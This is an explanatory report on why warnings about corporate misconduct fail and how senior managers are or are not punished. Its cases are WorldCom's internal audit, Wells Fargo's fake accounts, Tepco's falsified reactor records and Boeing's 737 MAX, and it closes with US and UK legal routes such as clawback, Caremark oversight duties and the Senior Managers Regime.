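An expense reduces profit at once, while the cost of an asset reduces it gradually over the asset's life. If a company spends $100 million on carrying calls and records it as an asset with a ten-year life, it shows a cost of $10 million in the first year, and its profit looks $90 million higher. WorldCom recorded $3.852 billion of expenses as assets over five quarters.

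The false entries could be traced because they were now recorded as capital spending. In the spring of 2002 the internal audit team under Cynthia Cooper, a vice president, began to examine that spending. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit until later in the year, and she refused. Beresford and colleagues recount that he and David Myers, the controller, discouraged the auditors, but they persisted. Myers eventually admitted to them that he could not support the entries.

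Internal audit reported partly to Sullivan. If he had been Cooper's only superior, he could have ordered her to stop the audit. But she could also go to the audit committee, chaired by Max Bobbitt, which ordered prompt attention to the matter. Sullivan got a chance to justify the accounting, but the company and its new external auditors, who had just replaced Arthur Andersen, rejected it. *WorldCom report lacking, SEC finds* (Pham and Healey, 2002) dates the discovery to May and Sullivan's dismissal to 25 June, weeks later. WorldCom (2002) told the SEC that an internal audit had led it to correct its accounts.

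WorldCom's internal audit succeeded, but late. The company had been understating its line costs for twelve quarters, and false or unsupported entries of all kinds came to more than $9 billion. People in finance and accounting had known or suspected, but most said nothing because they believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. An earlier audit of capital spending, in 2001, had not stopped the fraud.

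Later investigators admired WorldCom's internal auditors less than the public did. *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2003) criticises management's influence over internal audit, the department's lack of money, and flaws in how it planned audits and completed its reports. Thornburgh's final report put part of the blame on both internal audit and the audit committee, according to Nextgov's *WorldCom ills blamed on weak controls* (2004). WorldCom had by then promised to double its internal audit staff (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

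Timing also helped Cooper. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive whose demands had driven the fraud, resigned in April 2002, shortly before her team looked at capital spending. Beresford and colleagues describe a passive board that had relied on Ebbers and Sullivan. Direct access to the committee let Cooper bypass Sullivan, who might well have stopped her otherwise. Nobody can know whether the committee would have listened a year earlier, when Ebbers was still in charge and Andersen was still approving the accounts.

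### Does reporting to the board make auditors bolder?

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment that points the other way. In it, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The experiment varied the level of risk and whether the auditor would report to the audit committee or to management. Auditors who reported to the committee gave lower ratings. They also saw more danger to themselves in giving a high rating to the committee than to management. Splitting the assessment into parts did not bring the benefits researchers had expected.

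The result makes sense from the auditor's position. She can tell a manager that the fraud risk is high, and they discuss it and he fixes something. If she tells the committee instead, the directors start asking questions and the manager learns who prompted them. She has to work with him next week and may not see the directors until next quarter. A written case can't reproduce the trust that an auditor and a good committee chair may build over years, but *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) examined that relationship and found that a strong one did not change how likely auditors were to report.

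Evidence from real companies is more favourable to internal audit, though not to independence. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013), a dissertation that was the basis for a 2015 article, covers 1,398 company-years from 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege gave each internal audit function a single score based on the auditors' experience, certification, training and numbers, their reporting relationship with the audit committee, and the company's use of internal audit as a training ground for managers. He then compared the scores with credible allegations of deliberate illegal acts by executives, taken from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits.

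The average chance of such misconduct was 9.9% a year. A company whose internal audit scored one standard deviation above the mean had a chance about 2.3 percentage points lower, after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. When he split the score into competence and objectivity, only competence was related to misconduct. After a scandal, companies hired more experienced and better certified auditors.

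This is a correlation, and honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors. Like other counts of exposed fraud, the data also leave out anything that skilled auditors caught early and the company fixed quietly. Fewer cases therefore do not necessarily mean that executives were deterred.

Independence may still matter even though Ege found no link with objectivity. Ege could observe reporting relationships and similar arrangements, which may reveal little about whether an auditor feels free to speak. Independence and competence may also depend on each other, as the title of *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality: The Joint Importance of Independence and Competence* (2016) suggests. An auditor needs competence to tell a genuine valve test from an invented one, and enough independence not to rate the false reading medium for fear of the head of operations.

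### Who sets the auditor's pay, budget and career

An auditor's independence depends less on her reporting line, which determines who receives her report, than on who can reward or punish her for it. The board has only partial control over that. The Standards have the board approve the internal audit budget but leave her pay review with senior management. According to the global survey, the people who pressure chief audit executives are mostly at the very top of the organisation.

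Board approval makes the internal audit budget seem more secure than it is. Directors usually approve a figure prepared by the finance department, and they rarely know which audits a larger budget would have paid for. The chief audit executive must tell them what she can't do for lack of resources, but she may hesitate to complain about the finance chief in a meeting he attends. At WorldCom, internal audit was short of money and reported partly to the executive who was committing the fraud.

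Auditors' independence is hardest to protect where their careers are concerned. Many companies send promising staff through internal audit for two or three years before giving them a management job. This brings in people who know the business, but an auditor may be examining her next boss. No choice of reporting line removes that conflict. A company can reduce it by keeping some auditors on a separate career path, or by barring auditors from moving into a department they have recently audited.

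Reporting to the board therefore secures independence only where directors use their powers. An audit committee protects the chief audit executive when it sets her pay itself, agrees her budget with her without the finance chief present, and asks to see draft findings alongside the final ones. She has little protection if the committee meets her once a year and accepts a one-page summary. Auditors can judge how well their committee would protect them by what happened to the last person who brought it bad news.

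## Why does misconduct continue after repeated reports?

A warning can reach the auditors, the board or the regulator and still change nothing. At the American bank Wells Fargo, the Japanese utility Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco) and the aircraft maker Boeing, people with first-hand knowledge raised the problem long before anyone dealt with it. These cases are well known because the warnings failed. Companies that received similar warnings and fixed the fault quickly would have attracted much less attention. The three cases therefore help explain how reports fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

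### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, set its branches targets for how many accounts, cards and other products to sell. Some employees who couldn't honestly meet the targets opened accounts without customers' consent. Others moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look used. The fullest account of how the bank responded is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of the bank's independent directors and a law firm conducted the inquiry behind it, which included 100 interviews.

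The targets were designed to be hard to meet. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

Wells Fargo noticed an increase in employee cheating in 2002 and responded with a task force and ethics training. In August 2004 a manager in its Internal Investigations group wrote a report on what staff called "gaming". Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. According to the report, employees felt they couldn't reach their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had sharply reduced such dismissals by changing their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals.

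The chief auditor, an employment lawyer and several Community Bank managers received this report, but nobody appears to have passed it to anyone more senior. Four months later the task force sent a memo about its work to Carrie Tolstedt, who then ran regional banking and later the whole Community Bank. The memo left out what the investigator had written. The bank announced the end of its sales goals in September 2016, twelve years after the investigator had proposed ending them.

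Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The bank had grown through a merger, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. In July 2012 the head of corporate security warned senior auditors and others of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". The auditors did not follow up, and one said he had assumed the sender was doing so. Regional executives also told Tolstedt's team that the goals were producing worthless accounts, but her team took this as an attempt to bargain for lower goals.

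The bank responded mainly by dismissing low-level employees. About 5,300 employees lost their jobs for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people senior to a branch manager left after an investigation into such violations, and the highest-ranking of them was two levels above a branch manager.

When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of Community Bank staff a year for cheating, he and Tolstedt took it as proof that almost everyone behaved well. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, so it could not show how many had cheated. A low number of hotline reports has the same limitation.

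Claudia Russ Anderson, Tolstedt's former risk officer, still defends the number of dismissals. She told American Banker, in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that 5,300 dismissals across 6,000 branches come to less than one per branch per year. That is correct, but over the five years there were nearly nine dismissals for every ten branches.

The bank also limited how much misconduct it could detect. In late 2013 it paused its proactive monitoring for some months. It said it was looking for the root cause, but a senior personnel executive also wrote of limiting the damage from further dismissals, in the hope that a newspaper story would stay local. When the bank searched for staff who had altered customers' phone numbers to prevent satisfaction surveys, it counted only those with at least 50 changes in three months. According to a Banking Dive report on Tolstedt's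 sentencing, the Justice Department asserted that the bank had investigated only the most extreme 0.01% to 0.05% of employees with flagged activity.

Internal auditors rated the monitoring of sales misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and again in December 2013. They said this was because it identified violations and the bank dismissed the people responsible, so they treated a rising number of dismissals as evidence that the controls worked. In 2012 they judged the bonus plans adequately balanced after reading the plan documents, without interviewing any bankers. They also relied on a quality team inside the Community Bank instead of inspecting branches themselves. They found faults in that team's work in 2012, judged the repair inadequate in 2013, and started visiting branches only after finding in 2014 that the faults remained.

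The auditors argued that business managers were responsible for finding root causes, while internal audit's job was to check whether controls operated. An administrative judge rejected this argument in a recommended decision (OFIA, 2022) and faulted the chief auditor, David Julian, for failing to identify the root cause in time. Managers did know the business better, but asking a dozen branch employees why their colleagues cheated would have been ordinary audit work.

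The directors' role is harder to judge because they wrote the main account of it. Wells Fargo's directors say nobody identified sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk until February 2014. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft answer included the 1% figure, but the figure was removed after a phone call, and none of the participants interviewed could remember why. The directors were instead told of 230 dismissals from one investigation. The bank's internal count, which included resignations, was 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. The directors say they first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements of September 2016.

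According to *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest category of hotline cases and dismissals. The directors acknowledge that their audit committee's papers mentioned the subject in most quarters, but in reports of 50 to 150 pages that never marked it as important. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critique published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes inquiries like the directors' own as only nominally independent. The directors were certainly misinformed in 2015, but they could have asked years earlier why sales violations were repeatedly the largest category.

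Outside pressure ended the sales goals. The *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the branches in 2013, the city attorney sued in 2015, and in September 2016 he and two federal agencies announced settlements with the bank. Five days later the bank said it would drop the goals.

Wells Fargo's senior managers lost almost nothing over sales misconduct before the scandal became public. The heads of risk and personnel advised against any pay cuts over the misconduct for 2013 and 2014. For 2015, they recommended cutting some managers' incentive pay by 1% to 3%. After the scandal became public, the board dismissed five Community Bank executives for cause and cancelled or recovered more than $180 million in pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt.

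Tolstedt is the only executive who faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination over a 2015 memo that omitted the number of dismissals and resignations. According to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*, she received three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. The OCC separately fined her $17 million and banned her from banking. Stumpf paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban.

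Three executives fought the OCC's charges, and their penalties first grew and then almost vanished.

| | Sought in January 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | No fine, no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

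The first column comes from the charges the OCC (2020) announced, and the second from Banking Dive. Julian and McLinko settled in April 2025, which ended their appeal in Washington (OCC, 2025). Russ Anderson settled in October, shortly before the Eighth Circuit appeals court was due to hear her case. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) sets aside the decision against her and contains no admission or ruling on the merits. No appeals court ruled on whether the auditors or the risk officer had failed in their duties.

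In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian calls his settlement with the OCC a win. The OCC maintains that its case was fully supported, and counts more than $43 million in penalties from the former executives. The retired judge who heard the cases told American Banker that the agency may have expected to lose in the appeals courts.

Much less is known about the people who reported the misconduct. The directors' lawyers found no pattern of retaliation, but called their review limited and unfinished. Only three of the 11 former employees they asked for interviews agreed. The bank's own employment lawyers reviewed the files of 885 people, most of whom had given their names to the hotline and been disciplined in some way within a year, and thought that eight of the files raised concerns. Employee files are weak evidence about retaliation, because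 a manager who wants to punish someone for reporting misconduct will normally record some other reason.

### Tokyo Electric Power

Hundreds of people complained at Wells Fargo, but the Tepco affair began with one letter. On 3 July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American General Electric employee who had inspected Tepco's reactors, wrote to the Japanese authorities, giving his real name and address. According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), he reported that Tepco had falsified reports about cracks in a reactor shroud, the steel cylinder around the core, at Fukushima. The New York Times' *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (2011) identifies the cracked component as a steam dryer instead.

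The nuclear safety agency gave the whistleblower's name to Tepco in late 2000, against the government's own policy on informants. Someone at Tepco might have guessed who he was, since few outsiders had inspected the damaged parts, but the agency removed any doubt. According to The New York Times, the disclosure effectively blackballed him.

The public heard nothing for two years. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that the ministry responsible had worked with Tepco to resolve the differences between the company's reports and the actual condition of the reactors, without ordering new inspections or taking any other public action. Officials needed Tepco's help to check old inspection records, but they could have got it without letting the company decide how quickly the truth became public.

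In 2002 the agency disclosed falsified records and hidden cracks at 13 of Tepco's 17 reactors, and Tepco admitted the facts the same day. The agency also maintained that the plants were safe. Nuke Info Tokyo points out in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* that this assessment rested on Tepco's own calculations.

Senior managers at Tepco faced consequences much sooner than those at Wells Fargo. Nobuya Minami, the president, announced within days that he and several other executives would resign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reports that the company had admitted falsifying 29 safety reports over 15 years and that five reactors were to shut for inspection. Regulators later found that Tepco had also manipulated airtightness checks on a Fukushima reactor in 1991 and 1992. They planned to close that reactor for a year, the harshest penalty short of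 cancelling its licence, according to *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*.

The resignations did not lead to all the falsification being revealed. In January 2007 Tepco admitted to nearly 200 falsifications of technical data at three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* adds that the company would probably escape punishment because a three-year time limit had passed. The 29 and the 200 may count different things, so the 29 can't be treated as a fraction of the 200. But many of the employees who knew about the older cases must have said nothing in 2002, when falsified records were a national issue.

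### Boeing

Boeing had problems with both an aircraft design and a factory. The 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

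Staff had noticed the weakness early. An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

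The FAA delegates much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees, who act on the regulator's behalf while the company pays their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by a congressional committee, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure in this role. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it could hardly afford to hire, but it also means that these employees depend on Boeing for promotion even when they have to raise questions with the regulator that Boeing would rather not answer.

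Boeing had a strong commercial reason to describe the MCAS software as a minor change. It wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 plant near Seattle, gave a separate warning. He urged the head of the programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but the line kept running. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and in February 2019 to the board, which received his letter before the second crash. Whether factory conditions contributed to the crashes is disputed.

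After the Lion Air crash, analysts at the regulator, the FAA, estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crash followed less than five months after the first, and regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

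In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met the terms of an agreement for three years. Boeing was to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and only about a tenth a criminal penalty. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

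Nobody has gone to prison over the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting it. A Delaware court had by then allowed shareholders to sue the directors over their oversight of safety.

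In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and kept no record of it. In its 2025 report, the safety board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, which had repeatedly found faults in how Boeing workers recorded the removal of parts but had failed to make the company correct them.

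The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department replaced it with an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to intervene.

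The employees who had reported problems fared worse than Muilenburg. Pierson retired in August 2018, two months after his first letter. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's plant in South Carolina, filed a federal retaliation complaint in 2017. The complaint was still unresolved in March 2024, when he took his own life during a week of testimony in the case.

### Why the warnings changed so little

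Misconduct continued at Wells Fargo even though its investigators were largely independent. The bank's directors found that the Internal Investigations group worked free of pressure from the business and proved one case after another. But each investigation determined only whether a particular banker had broken a rule, and the personnel department, which held records of all the cases, had no means of combining them. The one investigator who did combine them, in 2004, found the cause. To stop the misconduct, the bank also needed someone with the job of asking why the cases were so similar and the standing to put the answer before the board.

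At Wells Fargo, the Community Bank's risk officer was not independent, because she worked for Carrie Tolstedt, who ran that division. The company's chief risk officer depended on the division's risk officer for information about it, and he could only try to persuade Tolstedt to act.

Dismissing junior staff at Wells Fargo had little effect because the sales targets stayed. Suppose a branch's customers want 100 new accounts a year, while its target starts at 110 and rises by 10% annually. To meet it, staff must sell 10 unwanted accounts in the first year, 21 in the second, 33 in the third and 61 in the fifth. If the bank dismisses the banker who opened the unwanted accounts but still counts them in the baseline for later targets, the replacement inherits a target even harder to meet honestly. Wells Fargo's regional managers described this problem to their superiors.

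The bank's figures fit that explanation. The targets grew more slowly from 2013, and allegations then fell. The pause in monitoring may explain some of that fall. But the share of new accounts that customers put money into does not depend on detecting misconduct, and it shows the same pattern. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose to above 95% in 2016.

Staff at the other companies faced different pressures. A Tepco engineer who reported a crack could force the company into expensive repairs, and a Boeing employee who drew attention to MCAS could leave the company owing the discounts it had promised. The resignations at Tepco removed the people at the top but did not reduce the cost of reporting a crack. Severe sanctions on senior managers can change what their successors are willing to tolerate, but there is no good evidence that sanctions alone did so in any of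 the three cases.

For practical reasons, all three regulators relied on the company for information they needed to check it. OCC examiners planned a broad review of Wells Fargo's sales practices in 2013, but could not complete it because the subject was complex and they had too few staff. Instead, they did a "high level" review of the bonus scheme and found nothing that would encourage aggressive selling. They sent their letter in January 2014, after the newspaper articles had appeared.

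Lack of staff does not fully explain why misconduct continues after repeated reports. In January 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked Carrie Tolstedt, Wells Fargo's head of community banking, about 700 whistleblower complaints of manipulation of the bonus scheme. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it investigated and dealt with. The OCC's own reviewers found no evidence that anyone tested that answer. The Treasury's inspector general, who oversees the OCC, also concluded in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) that the OCC had missed chances to act.

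Problems the regulator found could also go uncorrected. In March 2010 the OCC formally required Wells Fargo to build a bank-wide system for managing complaints, which might have brought the scattered warnings together. Examiners postponed the follow-up, then closed the requirement in October 2013 although the bank had not fully corrected the problem. They moved the unfinished work into a broader requirement with a deadline of January 2016. The bank still had not finished when the OCC included the complaint system in its consent order later that year.

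## When are senior managers punished, and what shields them?

Hardly any law punishes senior managers just because misconduct happened below them. Punishing a manager requires proof about that particular person, and the proof required depends on who is acting. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in her, but a prosecutor usually has to show what she knew, and a warning that stopped three levels below her does not help show that.

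| Route | Who acts | What they must show about the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Board | Nothing, unless it wants to withhold severance pay |
| Clawback after a correction of the accounts (US) | Company | That the pay was too high on the corrected figures |
| False certification of accounts (US) | Prosecutors | Knowledge that the certified report was wrong |
| Ban from banking (US) | Bank regulators | Misconduct that caused harm or brought a gain, plus dishonesty or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety |
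| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | Prosecutors | Authority to prevent or correct the violation |
| Duty of oversight (Delaware) | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Bad faith |
| Senior Managers and Certification Regime (UK) | Financial regulators | Failure to take reasonable care or reasonable steps |

### Dismissal and clawback

A board can dismiss a chief executive without going to court, but it often pays him to leave quietly. If it dismisses him "for cause", it can withhold severance pay and unvested shares, but he can sue over whether there was a cause. In November 2019, McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee and let him keep shares and options worth tens of millions of dollars. The following year it found evidence of other relationships that he had hidden from its investigators. It sued him, and in December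 2021 he returned more than $105 million. McDonald's could show that he had lied, whereas an executive who had only left staff complaints unread would probably have kept the money.

American law makes clawback of executive pay compulsory only after a company corrects its accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct led to the correction, even someone else's misconduct, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and share-sale profits. Under a 2022 SEC rule, listed companies must recover excess incentive pay from all their executive officers for the three years before a correction, whoever was at fault, and may not insure or reimburse them for the loss.

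Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 1% of profit. The company reports a profit of $500 million and pays her $5 million, then corrects the profit to $400 million. Under the 2022 rule she returns $1 million and keeps $4 million, even if she ordered the false entries. The head of operations at the hypothetical gas plant would return nothing, because faked valve readings don't usually lead a company to correct its accounts. Companies can write wider clawback terms into their contracts, but no general rule requires this.

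### Signing the accounts

Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the external auditor and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

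The weak point of the certification law is the phrase "to their knowledge". Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under it. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud, but he maintained that they had kept it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Many companies now have lower-ranking managers sign their own certificates before the chief executive signs hers. This can expose a problem, because a regional manager may refuse to sign. It also gives the chief executive written evidence that they told her things were fine.

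### Bans, and what happens without them

A large part of a ban's value is that nobody else can serve it for the manager. Bank regulators can impose bans, and the SEC can ask a court to bar someone from running listed companies if they broke the anti-fraud rules and are unfit to serve. The American nuclear regulator can exclude people from licensed work for deliberate misconduct, but not for an honest mistake.

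Without a ban, people whom one firm dismisses can often start again at another. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a misconduct record. At some of the largest firms, the share was above 15%. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but an earlier draft of the paper (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) reported that 44% of these found new work in the industry within a year. So of every 100 advisers caught in misconduct, about 50 keep their jobs and another 22 soon find new ones. The same draft found that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

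Some firms have persistent misconduct while others have clean records, so an adviser dismissed by a strict employer can find work elsewhere. Most of these advisers are not senior managers, and a new employer can hardly overlook a chief executive's public disgrace. But dismissal protects the industry's customers only if other employers care why it happened.

### When ignorance is no defence

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets prosecutors convict an executive without proving knowledge or intent. It applies mainly to food, drugs and medical devices, where Congress decided that consumers could not protect themselves.

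John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a large American supermarket chain. Federal inspectors told him in 1970 about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. They found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and still saw signs of them there in 1972. Park said he had given the matter to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so. The repeat finding also weakened his defence that he had relied on trusted subordinates, because the problems in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt them.

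His fine was $250, but penalties under the doctrine can be heavier. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. A manager can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The doctrine also requires a violation, so it does not cover a danger that breaks no rule.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

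Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide what directors owe them. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about wrongdoing. The state's supreme court later said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. In either case, the claimant must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

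Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. They must usually also show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. For two decades, judges dismissed nearly all such cases early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it more realistic to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors argued that the company had met its regulatory requirements and that managers had briefed them on operations. The court allowed the suit to go ahead, reasoning that food safety is so central to a company that makes only ice cream that directors must make some effort to monitor it themselves.

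In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the directors did not regularly discuss it. The judge also let the shareholders pursue their claim that the board had ignored the warning from the first 737 MAX crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither the Blue Bell case nor the Boeing case went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

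Board minutes are important in these suits because shareholders can ask to see them before suing, and the minutes will contain nothing about safety if the board never discussed it. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right largely to formal documents, which makes executives' emails harder to obtain.

A ruling on McDonald's in January 2023 extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The judge ruled that officers must watch for wrongdoing in their own area and report serious warnings upward. That would cover the head of operations at the gas plant. In March the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. The board could therefore decide for itself whether to sue Fairhurst,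 so the shareholders' suit against him failed too.

### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because nobody could establish who had been responsible for what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force for banks since 2016, assigns responsibility in advance. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. Every year, firms certify that staff in other risky jobs are fit to hold them, and conduct rules apply to almost everyone at the firm.

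If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can pursue the senior manager in charge of that area under the "duty of responsibility". They must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original plan was to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped it before the regime began. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a lawyers' commentary from May 2026, reports that regulators have not brought any cases under this duty. They have used the conduct rules instead.

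Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In June 2016 a director received an anonymous letter about an executive Staley had brought to the bank, and about how Staley had dealt with concerns over the same man at a previous employer. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, Staley believed a malicious outsider had written the letter. He asked the bank's security staff to identify the author. The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him not to, and he stopped.

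On 8 July compliance staff told him that the allegations looked unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Without checking, he told the security staff that he had clearance to resume the search. By the end of the month they knew when and where the sender had bought the postage and how much it had cost, and they were trying to get video of the purchase. They did not get the video and never identified the author.

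The regulators did not have to prove that Staley wanted to retaliate. The PRA accepted that he had misunderstood the conversation, but found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. Since the letter was partly about him, he should have kept out of the investigation. The PRA set his fine at 10% of his annual income of £4.59 million, then cut it by 30% to £321,230 because he settled early. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave, fined him the same amount, bringing the total to about 14% of his annual income.

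Barclays also made a "very significant adjustment" to Staley's pay, as quoted in Central Banking's *UK regulators fine Barclays chief for whistleblowing failure*. The British regulators did not fine the bank, but the Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to report every year, until the end of 2020, on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In December 2018 the New York State Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million over Staley's attempts to identify the whistleblower.

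The PRA placed the breach at the lower end of the scale and gave the failure of the search as one reason its impact was modest. But Barclays staff may have concluded that their chief executive could hunt for the author of a complaint about himself and keep his job. He paid a fine for poor judgement about a whistleblower and remained in his post until 2021. His career in finance ended with a ban over a different matter, a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban after finding that he had breached rules including the one on integrity (FCA, 2025).

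The other case concerns TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers. Over a weekend in April 2018 it moved them to a new computer system, and its online, telephone and branch services broke down. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) deals with Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, who was responsible for overseeing SABIS, the supplier that built the system. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, and Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish arm.

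Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that it was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was partly relying on assurances from its own suppliers. The PRA describes parts of the letter as statements of good intention or expectation, when TSB needed facts about completed work. Abarca told the board he was satisfied with the letter but did not include it in the board papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had tested its suppliers' assurances, and he had not formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller transfers went wrong.

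The PRA found no dishonesty or recklessness, only a failure to take reasonable steps. It set the fine at 15% of his income, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. TSB had already paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

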